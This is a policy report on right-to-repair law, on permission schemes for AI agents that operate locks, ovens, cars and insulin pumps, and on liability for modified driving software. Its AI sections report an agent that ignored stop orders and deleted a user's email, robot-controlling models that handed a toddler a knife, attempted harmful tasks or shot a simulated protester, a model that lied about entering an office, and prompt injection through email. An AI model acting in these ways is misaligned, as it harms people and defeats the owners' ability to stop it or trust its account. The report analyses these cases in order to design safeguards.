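Under a settlement reached on 8 July 2026, Deere must give farmers and independent mechanics the repair resources its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. According to Faegre Drinker, these include manuals, software functions and the ability to read and clear fault codes. Deere must share a new repair tool only once more than half of its US dealers have it. Deere also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a private lawsuit by farmers. A judge gave that deal preliminary approval in May, and one objection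 was still outstanding at the end of July.

Because Deere settled, no court decided whether its restrictions protected anyone. The terms show how a regulator can keep a useful lock while limiting its commercial side effects. A modern diesel tractor shuts down when its emissions system fails, which protects people who breathe the exhaust. Under the settlement, farmers can restart the machine themselves after a shutdown instead of waiting for a dealer during harvest. Federal law still forbids removing the emissions controls, as owners of more than half a million pickup trucks have done.

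The settlement covers repair only. Deere does not have to accept a steering or harvesting program that somebody else wrote.

### Newag's trains

The accusation against the Polish train maker Newag is more serious, because its software allegedly disabled working trains. SPS, an independent workshop, had won a contract to overhaul Newag trains for a regional operator in Lower Silesia. Some of them would not start after the overhaul, although the mechanics could find nothing wrong. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why.

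In December 2023 the researchers publicly reported that the control software on some trains contained code that stopped the train from running after it had stood for days at map coordinates matching competitors' workshops. They reported other triggers, including the replacement of a part.

Newag denies putting any such locks in its software. It said outsiders who interfere with a train's control system endanger passengers, and it sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The researchers replied that they had left the trains' software unchanged. Polish prosecutors opened an investigation. At the end of 2024 the lawsuits were still pending, and no court had ruled on whether Newag wrote the locks.

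If the researchers are right, safety cannot explain a lock triggered by a visit to a competitor's yard, because such a visit does not make a train dangerous. A manufacturer worried about bad repairs could have the train record any replaced parts and require an inspection before it carried passengers. Newag's point about interference is sound in general, since altered train software could kill people. But that is an argument against changing the code, and the researchers made their findings by reading it. Outsiders also uncovered what a manufacturer's software was doing in the Volkswagen case.

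### Copyright exemptions

In the United States, breaking a software lock can be illegal even if the owner only wants to fix a machine. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, generally prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the program inside a tractor or ventilator. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses.

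The current exemptions, which include repairs to vehicles and medical devices, took effect on 28 October 2024 and last three years. The head of the Copyright Office recommended renewing every exemption that somebody had petitioned to renew, according to the Federal Register (2024). The repair campaigner Nathan Proctor noted in TechNation that the medical exemption survived significant opposition from device manufacturers.

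The two copyright exemptions treat modification differently. The one for cars, boats and farm vehicles covers diagnosis, repair and "lawful modification" of a vehicle function. The one for medical devices covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair, all measured against the device's specifications. The exemptions therefore protect an owner who breaks a software lock to alter a car lawfully, but not a patient who breaks one to change how a pump doses insulin.

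The exemptions are also limited in practice. They protect the person who breaks the lock, but a separate part of the statute still prohibits selling the tools for doing it, and few farmers or hospital technicians could write their own. Other laws, including those on road safety, emissions and medical devices, still apply in full.

The Librarian's procedure is also a poor way to judge safety. Congress listed five factors for the Librarian to consider. Three concern the availability of works and the effect on research, teaching and criticism, and one concerns the market for the works. The Librarian can consider safety only under the fifth, which covers anything else the Librarian finds appropriate.

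The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review of exemptions. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, and the office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### What state laws leave out

Most state repair laws cover phones, laptops and household appliances, and exclude much of the hardware that can injure people.

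| States | Safety-critical hardware covered | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Maine | Cars | The laws apply only to vehicles |
| Colorado | Farm machines, powered wheelchairs | Cars, other medical devices, industrial equipment |
| Maryland, Nevada | Powered wheelchairs, and in Nevada other mobility devices | The laws apply only to these devices |
| Washington | Powered wheelchairs and other mobility devices | Cars, farm machines |
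| Minnesota, New York, Kansas | Little or none | Cars, medical devices, and some farm or heavy equipment |

No state has passed a repair law aimed at medical devices, except for wheelchairs and other mobility aids. An insulin pump user therefore has no right under state law to the pump's diagnostic software.

Lawmakers can require manufacturers to help reset a software lock without banning the lock, as Colorado has done. Colorado's *House Bill 24-1121*, which extended the state's repair law to most electronics from January 2026, also restates the rules for tractors and powered wheelchairs. If a repair triggers an electronic security lock on one of these machines, the manufacturer must supply whatever the owner or workshop needs to reset it. The manufacturer may do so through a secure release system, so it can check who is asking. Colorado does not require this for phones and laptops, so the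 rule applies to the machines more likely to hurt somebody.

The same bill bans some uses of parts pairing, which uses software to tie a component to one particular device. Manufacturers may not use pairing to block a working replacement part or make the device perform worse, but they may use it to record and display past repairs. The ban does not cover tractors or wheelchairs. The bill does not authorize anyone to alter electronic equipment so that it violates state or federal law.

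Courts have rarely tested these laws. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported the first case under Colorado's law in September 2026.

Campaigners now want the exclusions removed. The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation* (2026) sets out a model bill for 2027 that state legislators can copy. The 2026 model bill recommended excluding motor vehicles, but the new one drops the exclusions for vehicles, farm equipment and medical equipment, and covers anything on general sale that depends on digital electronics. It would cover an insulin pump or an off-the-shelf industrial controller, but not a saw line built for one workshop.

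The model bill keeps its ban on parts pairing, though the ban is harder to justify on this hardware than on a phone. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the ‘Right to Repair’ Landscape in 2026* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers, points out that pairing has many legitimate functions. Blocking unknown brake sensors may protect drivers from bad copies, or it may protect the carmaker's parts sales. A legislature could require cars to accept any sensor that passes a published test and to warn the driver about one that fails.

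### What the evidence measured

Manufacturers make two separate safety claims: that independent workshops do worse or riskier repairs than authorised ones, and that open access helps attackers.

In 2018, the FDA examined the quality of medical device servicing in a report that Congress had ordered. After reviewing public comments, complaints and reports of injuries and deaths, it concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show a widespread public health problem that would justify new rules. It also called independent servicing critical to American healthcare. Most of the reports that blamed harm on bad servicing actually concerned remanufacturing.

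That last finding supports drawing the line between repair and modification, and it counts against people who change what a device does. But the FDA could not compare accident rates, because incident reports often don't say who last worked on a device and nobody counts how many repairs each group does. The report is also eight years old, and many more devices now connect to the internet.

The FTC's 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, found "scant evidence" for most of the reasons manufacturers gave for restricting repair. The agency had held a workshop in 2019 and invited comments and research. Manufacturers had warned that independent repairers might injure customers or misuse their data, but had supplied no figures to show that independent repairers did so more often than authorised ones.

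Manufacturers had strong reason to send the FTC figures on injuries from bad repairs, so the absence of such figures is some evidence against their safety case for restricting repair. That evidence is weaker for cars and medical pumps, because much of the FTC's material concerned phones and other consumer goods, where a bad repair is rarely fatal. The agency assessed arguments but did not measure injuries.

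In support of the claim about attackers, NHTSA's June 2023 letter described a possible mass attack but mentioned no actual one. In the Jeep case, the researchers got in through the manufacturer's own connection, so the recall is a reason to restrict remote commands for everyone, including dealers and manufacturers, but it gives little reason to stop a mechanic from using a wired connection to release the parking brake of a parked car.

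Many carmakers put a secure gateway between the diagnostic port and the rest of the car, and a workshop must register with the manufacturer, and often pay, to get through it. Registration has some security value because the manufacturer can trace misuse and cancel a stolen login, but charging for access adds none. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Fiat Chrysler's Italian arm, which had required independent workshops to register, connect to its server and buy a subscription. The court held that EU law did not let a carmaker add such conditions to diagnostic access. It was interpreting a regulation and did not decide whether the gateway made cars safer.

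Wiens and colleagues want US lawmakers to stop requiring secure gateways for routine repairs and to cap software prices at $1,000 a year per car. They estimate that mechanics lose 83 million hours a year buying, downloading and logging in to manufacturers' software, and they value that time at about $12 billion, or roughly $145 an hour. Their organisations campaign for repair rights, and mechanics would still lose some of that time if the software were free. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises manufacturers that a security or safety reason must be documented and narrow, or others may treat it as a pretext.

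*Closing Shop* reports that 88% of surveyed mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. Some of the drivers will have gone to a dealer. Others may have kept driving with the fault, especially in rural areas, since more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer. If one of those cars crashed, the records would list a brake or sensor failure but not the software lock that delayed the repair.

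## AI agents that act on physical devices: what permissions they should have

A general AI agent can operate a machine through the same controls its owner uses, without reading or changing the machine's code. The owner then has to decide which actions the agent may take and when, and how a person can stop it. These questions differ from those in repair disputes, which are about who may access the code.

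OpenClaw brought this decision into many households. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and by 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The free, open-source program usually runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to files, online accounts and devices. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that early users called it "AI with hands". Add-ons called skills contain instructions for using a particular service or gadget. Owners send requests through WhatsApp or Telegram, so people who write no code can use it, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*.

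### Homes, robots and a rover

*OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, connected an AI agent he calls Dobby to his home's lights, blinds, heating and cooling, sound system, pool, spa and security functions in January 2026. He used to need several apps for these and now types requests on WhatsApp. Dobby also uses the security cameras to tell him when a FedEx truck has left a parcel.

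In *I Let the OpenClaw AI Control My Smart Home*, Leymarie, the founder of the smart-home system Gladys Assistant, describes connecting OpenClaw to that system. The result impressed him, but he ran the agent on a separate rented machine and advises against installing it on the computer that runs the smart home.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several ways for language models to control simulated robots, a robot arm and a real four-legged robot. The models mostly failed when they had to set the joint forces themselves. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second, and the models could supply only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked. The models did much better when they gave orders to a ready-made walking program or wrote their own control program.

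Four months later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported tests of models controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten attempts. But together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine.

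AI control of robots is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second for robot control, ahead of every system designed only for robots. However, it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

There are fewer public examples from vehicles and factories. Claude planned a route for a NASA rover on Mars, and engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. The chatbots that Apple allowed into CarPlay cannot control the car. Berman and colleagues think a language model could plausibly already run a fixed robot arm in a workshop, because an arm bolted to a bench does not have to balance.

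### Finishing the job and doing no harm

Artificial Analysis scored whether a model completed its task. Other researchers have looked at what happens to people nearby.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded safely when a situation was described in words, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The scenes were designed to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't predict how often it would happen in real kitchens. The results do show that a model's safe responses in conversation are poor evidence that it will act safely when controlling a robot.

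In the RoboHarm benchmark of September 2026, testers put two language models and a third model designed for robots in control of real two-armed robots and ordered them to do five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model declining one task. If every other trial was an attempt, the attempt rate would be 93%. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports 97%, so the two reports probably count differently. On either count, Popular AI seems right to conclude that a model's refusals are a weak boundary and that the machine needs limits of its own.

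### Software written on request

Until recently, owners who wanted a machine to behave differently had to learn some programming or trust someone who had. Now they can describe the program and have an AI system write it. Matt Schlicht, who launched a social network for AI agents in early 2026, says he wrote none of its code. AI systems can also write device software. Several of the models that Berman and colleagues tested wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, although none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor.

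Software that AI writes for device owners weakens one of the best arguments for owner control. People trusted OpenAPS partly because strangers had read its code and argued about its dose limits. If a parent with no programming experience asks an AI system for an insulin controller, perhaps nobody will read the code. The program may work well for months before it encounters a case that an experienced volunteer would have asked about immediately, such as a sensor that sends the same reading twice.

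Even if an owner approves only a short list of functions, an agent that can write and install software on the device can add others. Installing or changing device software should therefore require a separate permission.

One advantage of a written program over a live agent is that it follows the same rules every time it runs. An owner could ask an agent for a heating schedule, test it for a week and then leave it running without the agent. Nobody can approve each movement of a robot that makes 83 corrections a second, so a person can only approve its program. The device still needs a command limiter for cases the tests missed.

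### Why app permissions fit badly

Phone and car permissions grant apps access to functions in advance. This suits an ordinary app because its code is fixed, so a reviewer can inspect how it will use each function.

Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that OpenClaw, unlike a normal app, decides when to use its skills and how to chain them, so a small mistake in permissions can become a serious one. An agent with 12 functions and a five-step task has 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences, and the owner who approved the functions has considered almost none of those sequences.

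Suppose the owner lets an agent read the calendar and run the oven. The calendar shows dinner at home at seven, but the dinner has moved to a restaurant and nobody updated the entry. The agent therefore heats the oven in an empty house from half past six, even though each permission was sensible on its own.

Agents also act on text that other people wrote, such as emails and web pages, and someone may plant instructions in that text to misuse the agent's functions. MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* describes an assistant that controlled a speaker and Philips Hue lights and had access to its owner's Gmail. The risk is small with lights, but if such an assistant controlled a front door lock, instructions planted in an email could lead it to unlock the door.

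The third mismatch concerns identity. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, explains that by default the agent has every privilege of the user account that installed it. In a shared chat it may accept instructions from any participant, so in a family group a child or a visiting cousin could open the garage. If the agent logs in as the owner, the lock cannot tell them apart, so it cannot apply stricter rules to the agent or record which of them opened the door.

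### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This arrangement had worked on a small test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. In a post that the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that her instruction was lost in this step. The agent began deleting emails. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

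The agent deleted hundreds of messages, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Two safeguards failed because nothing outside the agent enforced them. The rule about asking first existed only as text in the agent's history, and the order to stop arrived as more text for the agent to process.

A few minutes matter more on a medical device. Insulin pumps commonly deliver a mealtime dose at about 1.5 units a minute. In the two minutes between those messages, a pump could deliver 3 units, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in someone whose glucose falls 40 mg/dL per unit.

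### Permission schemes

IMDA's guidance is the most complete public scheme for this kind of agent. It advises owners to grant only the files, applications and actions a task needs, and to run several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with broad access. For example, an owner could have one agent for mail and another for the house. Low-risk actions can then run automatically, while irreversible ones need a person's approval.

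IMDA wants the system to enforce that wait, because the agent can lose an instruction to wait. *Control Your Smart Home Using OpenClaw*, a guide from the hosting company Ampere.sh, sensibly lets the agent check whether a door is locked and requires confirmation before it unlocks one. But the guide relies on OpenClaw itself to ask for that confirmation, as Yue did.

The table applies each scheme to Yue's inbox.

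| Scheme | Effect on the inbox |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent could have listed messages but deleted none |
| Approval that the agent requests | None, because this is what failed |
| Approval that the mail service enforces | No deletions unless Yue agreed to them |
| Bounded action, such as 20 deletions an hour | A loss of 20 messages in the first hour |
| Time limit on access | A smaller loss if the limit was a few minutes, none prevented if it was a day |
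| Log kept outside the agent | No messages saved, but a list of what to restore |
| Stop control outside the agent | A loss of whatever went before she pressed it |
| No access to permanent deletion | Every message still recoverable |

Only read-only access would have fully protected the inbox without relying on Yue's attention, but she would have had to do all the deleting herself. The other permission schemes exist because people want agents to take such actions for them.

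Logs have to come from the device or from a service the agent cannot edit, because an agent's own account is a poor record of what it did. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' scenes, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. IMDA also warns that the computer clears OpenClaw's default log folder at every restart.

IMDA wants stop controls in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or change. Shutting down an agent does not turn off an oven it has already started. A stop control for a house should therefore cut the agent's access and also put each device into a safe state, which means off for an oven and the normal insulin schedule for a pump.

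One reason to put some functions out of reach of every agent is that, in tests, a model has used something nobody asked it to use. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models that were told to deliver a package with a simulated robot that also carried a weapon. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The difference between models is real, but if each of those three also had 30 runs per scene, the tests could have missed a shooting rate of up to about one in ten in a scene. A delivery robot doesn't need a weapon, and removing it prevents shootings whichever model the owner installs, now or later.

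Owners can enforce most of these limits only if the manufacturer helps. IMDA notes that restricting an agent's actions inside an application depends on whether the application offers such controls. If a lock's app has a single login for every function, the owner has to give the agent full access or none. Manufacturers could offer a separate agent login that allows only certain functions. If a manufacturer refuses in order to keep agents out, some owners will share the full password anyway.

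Owners should also test the agent's permissions by asking it to do things it should not be able to do and checking that it fails, as IMDA recommends. This is worthwhile with OpenClaw because version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still does not turn on its sandbox by default.

### Approving by habit

Requiring a person to approve each action may be the safest scheme short of read-only access, but only if that person reads the requests. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of people installing an Android app paid attention to its permission screen. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, reviewing hospital studies in 2006, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, though many of the overrides were justified. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.

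People who see a long run of good requests learn to approve them without looking. A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, because most requests are presumably fine. Suppose an agent asks its owner for approval 40 times a day and one request in a thousand is a mistake, which makes about 15 mistakes a year. If the owner reads only one request in five, about 12 of those mistakes go through.

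If the agent asks only about the two most serious actions each day, the owner might read nine requests in ten. One of the two daily requests would contain a mistake about every 16 months, and the owner would miss such a mistake about every 14 years. The other 38 actions each day would happen without approval, so asking less often is an improvement only if the device limits those actions enough to make a mistake tolerable.

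A good permission request states the consequence of the action as well as the function. For example, "Unlock the front door for 10 minutes; nobody is at home" gives the owner a specific reason to refuse, unlike "Allow lock control?" The device or its service should write this text, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe it wrongly.

### A lock, an oven, a car and a pump

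The schemes divide up differently on each device, depending on how quickly a mistake hurts somebody and whether anyone can undo it.

| Device | Freely | Within limits the device enforces | With a person's approval each time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | Lock it, report its state | Unlock for an expected visitor during a set hour | Unlock at any other time | Add users, turn off the log |
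| Oven | Turn it off, report its temperature | Lower the heat, shorten the cooking time | Start heating | Exceed its maximum time or temperature |
| Car | Report charge and tyre pressure | Warm an electric car's cabin for 15 minutes | Unlock the doors, move out of a parking space | Steer or brake in traffic, turn off emergency braking or driver monitoring |
| Insulin pump | Report glucose and past doses | Nothing | Fill in a meal entry for the wearer to confirm on the pump | Order a dose alone, change the maximum rate |

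An agent that can only read device data can still cause harm. A lock's state and a car's location together can reveal when a house is empty, so the agent should not be able to pass them on to strangers. The lock must also open by hand from the inside, whatever the agent or its stop control has done, so that people can get out in a fire.

A person should approve an agent's request to start an oven while standing at the appliance, because someone approving it remotely cannot see a tea towel on the hob or a plastic tray inside. Some ovens already block remote starts unless a person has enabled them at the appliance, and that rule suits agents well. The oven's own timer should end the cooking, so that the heat goes off even if the agent has crashed.

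The same car function can need different rules on different cars. Warming the cabin of an electric car uses some charge, but warming a petrol car means running the engine, and in a closed garage the exhaust can kill the people in the house. A general "climate control" permission would treat both cars the same, and only the carmaker's software is likely to have the information needed to tell them apart.

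Moving a parked car should require more than a single approval. UN steering rules let a driver move a car by remote control only while continuously holding the control, from no more than six metres away. An agent could hold down such a button indefinitely, so the rule protects a child behind the car only if a person has to hold it. Carmakers could ensure this by leaving remote control out of any login that an agent uses.

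An agent has the least to offer on an insulin pump, because a dosing program already adjusts the insulin continuously and a general agent would add only the ability to handle ordinary language. It could also misunderstand a number. If a wearer who needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate says "sixteen grams" and the agent records sixty, the dose rises from 1.6 units to 6. If each unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra 4.4 units would lower it by 176 mg/dL, which could be fatal for someone who started at 150 and went to sleep.

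Sequel tells people who have difficulty seeing not to use its twiist insulin pump, but a spoken interface might let some of them manage a pump without help. An agent could record the meal, and the pump could then read the dose aloud and wait for the wearer to press a button on the pump. The pump would have to enforce a maximum dose low enough not to kill a wearer who confirmed it while half asleep.

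## Who is liable when installed software causes harm

Suppose Anna fits a driving device to her car's windscreen and replaces its software with a fork maintained by Ben, a volunteer. She also lets an AI agent change the device's settings. When she complains that the ride is jerky, the agent selects the gentlest braking option, which Ben added to the fork. A week later, at dusk, her car comes up behind a broken-down van while she is reading a message. The car brakes too late and too softly, and hits Carl, who is setting out a warning triangle. He can never work again, and his medical bills and lost earnings come to $1 million.

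In this invented crash, investigators find four failures. The neural network, which Ben copied unchanged from the device's seller, recognised the van late. Ben's braking option was too weak for the speed. The agent chose that option without telling Anna what it would do, and Anna was not watching the road. Carl could sue any of the people and companies behind these failures, and perhaps also the carmaker, whose car followed the device's commands.

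### Negligence

To win a negligence claim in the United States, Carl has to show that someone owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so injured him. His claim against Anna is easy, because a driver using a Level 2 system has to watch the road.

Blaming the agent will not help Anna much. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She could still argue that she took reasonable care or that somebody else was also at fault. Courts in other states would probably reach the same result, since an AI agent is not a legal person who could share the blame.

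But Anna may not be able to pay. Many states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of liability insurance for each person they injure, so Carl needs a defendant with more money.

Ben probably isn't one. There is also little case law on whether someone who gives away code owes a duty to strangers whom a user later injures with it. Ben's licence disclaims all liability, but Carl never accepted it. Holding Ben liable would help Carl very little and might lead many other volunteers to stop publishing.

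The AI provider can pay. Carl would argue that a careful company would not let its agent weaken a car's braking without warning the driver. The provider would answer that Anna gave the agent access and that Ben labelled the option badly.

### Altered products

Under strict product liability, Carl has to show that a business sold a defective product and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. Ben is not in the business of selling anything, so Carl can bring this claim only against the companies.

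The companies have a defence that fits Anna's case closely. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law, which many state courts adopted, a seller is liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change" in its condition. Makers of industrial machines have relied on this idea for decades. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a teenage worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a danger its customer created.

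The same court narrowed the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case in which a supermarket removed the guard from a meat grinder that later injured a 17-year-old employee. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of foreseeable modifications. Workers bring many of these cases because workers' compensation laws usually stop them from suing their employer, which leaves only the machine's maker to sue.

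The carmaker has the strongest alteration defence in Anna's case. Its car was safe when it left the factory, and her device took over from the driver assistance the company had tested. Carl could reply that the company knew owners fit such devices and that NHTSA had advised carmakers to authenticate them. That argument has some chance in states that ask whether an alteration was foreseeable. But if courts hold carmakers liable for leaving cars open to such devices, carmakers will have a legal reason to lock out independent mechanics too.

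The seller of the device can also say that its customer replaced the software, but its defence is weaker because a company that offers owners a way to install custom software can hardly call the result unforeseeable. 汽车商业评论 suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility for forks of openpilot. If the fault lies in a feature that the fork added, whoever added it may be responsible. If it lies in the perception model, planning code or safety module that the fork kept, the inquiry may lead back to comma. On that reasoning, Carl has a claim against the seller for the network that recognised the van late, even though Ben's version was running.

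It is less settled whether an AI agent is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Carl's complaint would also be about design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on whether the app was a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products.

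### Dividing the bill

A US jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose it puts 50% on Anna, 25% on the seller, 15% on Ben and 10% on the AI provider, and clears the carmaker. States differ on how these percentages affect who pays and how much.

In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, Carl collects $250,000 from the seller and $100,000 from the AI provider. Anna's insurer pays its $25,000 limit, and neither she nor Ben can pay more, so Carl receives $375,000 of his $1 million. In a state that applies joint and several liability in full, he can collect the whole $1 million from the seller, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

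### "The driver is responsible"

Sellers of Level 2 systems tell drivers that they remain responsible throughout. In its notice for openpilot, comma goes further by denying that the software is a product and requiring users to cover the company's costs if anybody sues it over their use. Such terms may stop Anna from suing the seller, and might even let the seller pass its losses on to her, but they do not bind Carl.

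The most informative recent case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. He admitted fault, but in August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

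The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, and that Tesla should not have let it run on a road it wasn't designed for. This is only one jury's verdict, and Tesla built the entire car. But the victims were in Carl's position, and the jury found against Tesla despite its warnings and the driver's confession.

US crash investigators tend to put more of the blame on the driver. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes on drivers who relied too heavily on the automation. The agency also asked NHTSA to write safety rules for Level 2 systems, but NHTSA had not responded by the middle of the year. Carl's lawyers could not show the jury such a report, because federal law bars its use as evidence in claims for damages.

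Under NHTSA's test, equipment can be defective even when careless drivers contribute to its failures. In guidance on automated driving technology, NHTSA (2016) adopted a court's 1975 definition, under which equipment is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes failures that result from owner abuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The court added that the law also protects drivers who do not follow every instruction. A maker could easily foresee that a driver would stop watching the road because the car had steered perfectly for an hour.

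### What the US regulator can do

NHTSA cannot award Carl any money, but it can act against the seller. The 2016 guidance requires makers of aftermarket driving equipment, including software, to report safety defects to the agency. If a maker does not act, NHTSA can order a recall, even when no federal standard covers the technology. Either a record of failures or a known engineering cause is enough to support the order.

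The guidance would probably not exempt Ben just because he charges nothing, since the legal definition of vehicle equipment covers improvements that somebody "manufactured or sold". But a recall order would achieve little, because he is a volunteer with no list of users and no budget.

Section 30122 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), also bans manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from disabling a car's required safety equipment. This federal ban does not cover owners, as NHTSA confirmed in a 2002 letter to a company that adapts vehicles for disabled drivers, though it advised owners to check their state's law. NHTSA also explained that the ban covers a business paid to customise cars even when it follows the owner's instructions, so a garage could not disable the equipment for Anna, but the ban would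 not stop her from doing it herself.

The ban is also limited to equipment that the manufacturer fitted to comply with a federal safety standard. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to meet it. A device that switches off emergency braking on an older car therefore probably does not violate section 30122, although NHTSA could still call the device defective.

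Federal law restricts vehicle owners more on pollution than on safety. The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls after its sale. An owner therefore breaks federal law by removing a pickup's exhaust filter, but generally not by disabling its emergency braking.

### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. According to the European Parliament, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A device bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

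Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until Austria passes its law, a victim there generally cannot use the directive directly against a company.

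Under the directive, software is a product whether it comes on a device, as a download or through the cloud. Its developer is a manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault. The directive treats each party in Anna's case differently.

**Ben** is outside it, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Source code alone does not count as a product either. Ben would lose the exemption if he charged for the fork, or if he supplied it in exchange for personal data that he used for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The text does not mention donations, on which many volunteers rely.

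The directive covers **the seller** because it sells the device. Even its free software looks commercial if it collects driving data to train its models, as comma does. The seller will argue that the fork was outside its control. The directive supports that argument, since a manufacturer does not consent to outside software merely by making it possible to install. Carl could answer that the device itself is defective. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effect of other products on the device, so a device that accepts any fork and lets the fork remove every limit may not provide the safety the public can expect.

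If a company builds a volunteer's free code into its product, the company is liable for the code and the volunteer is not. Here, a volunteer has built the seller's neural network into his free fork, and the directive does not settle whether the seller is liable for it. The seller can argue that it never supplied the copy that failed.

**Anna** has certainly altered the car. The directive counts a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Where other product-safety rules set a threshold, that threshold applies instead. But a modifier becomes liable as a manufacturer only by supplying the product to others or putting it into service commercially, and a private owner does neither. A garage that fits such devices for customers meets this condition,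 and a delivery firm that modifies its own vans probably does too. A modifier can avoid this liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

**The AI provider** is a software manufacturer. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The provider would therefore find it hard to argue in its defence that nobody told the agent to weaken the brakes. If the agent is free software from volunteers, Carl would have to pursue the company whose language model runs it and argue that the model was the defective part.

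**The carmaker** probably owes nothing, for much the same reason as in the United States, unless its car lacked security that EU rules required.

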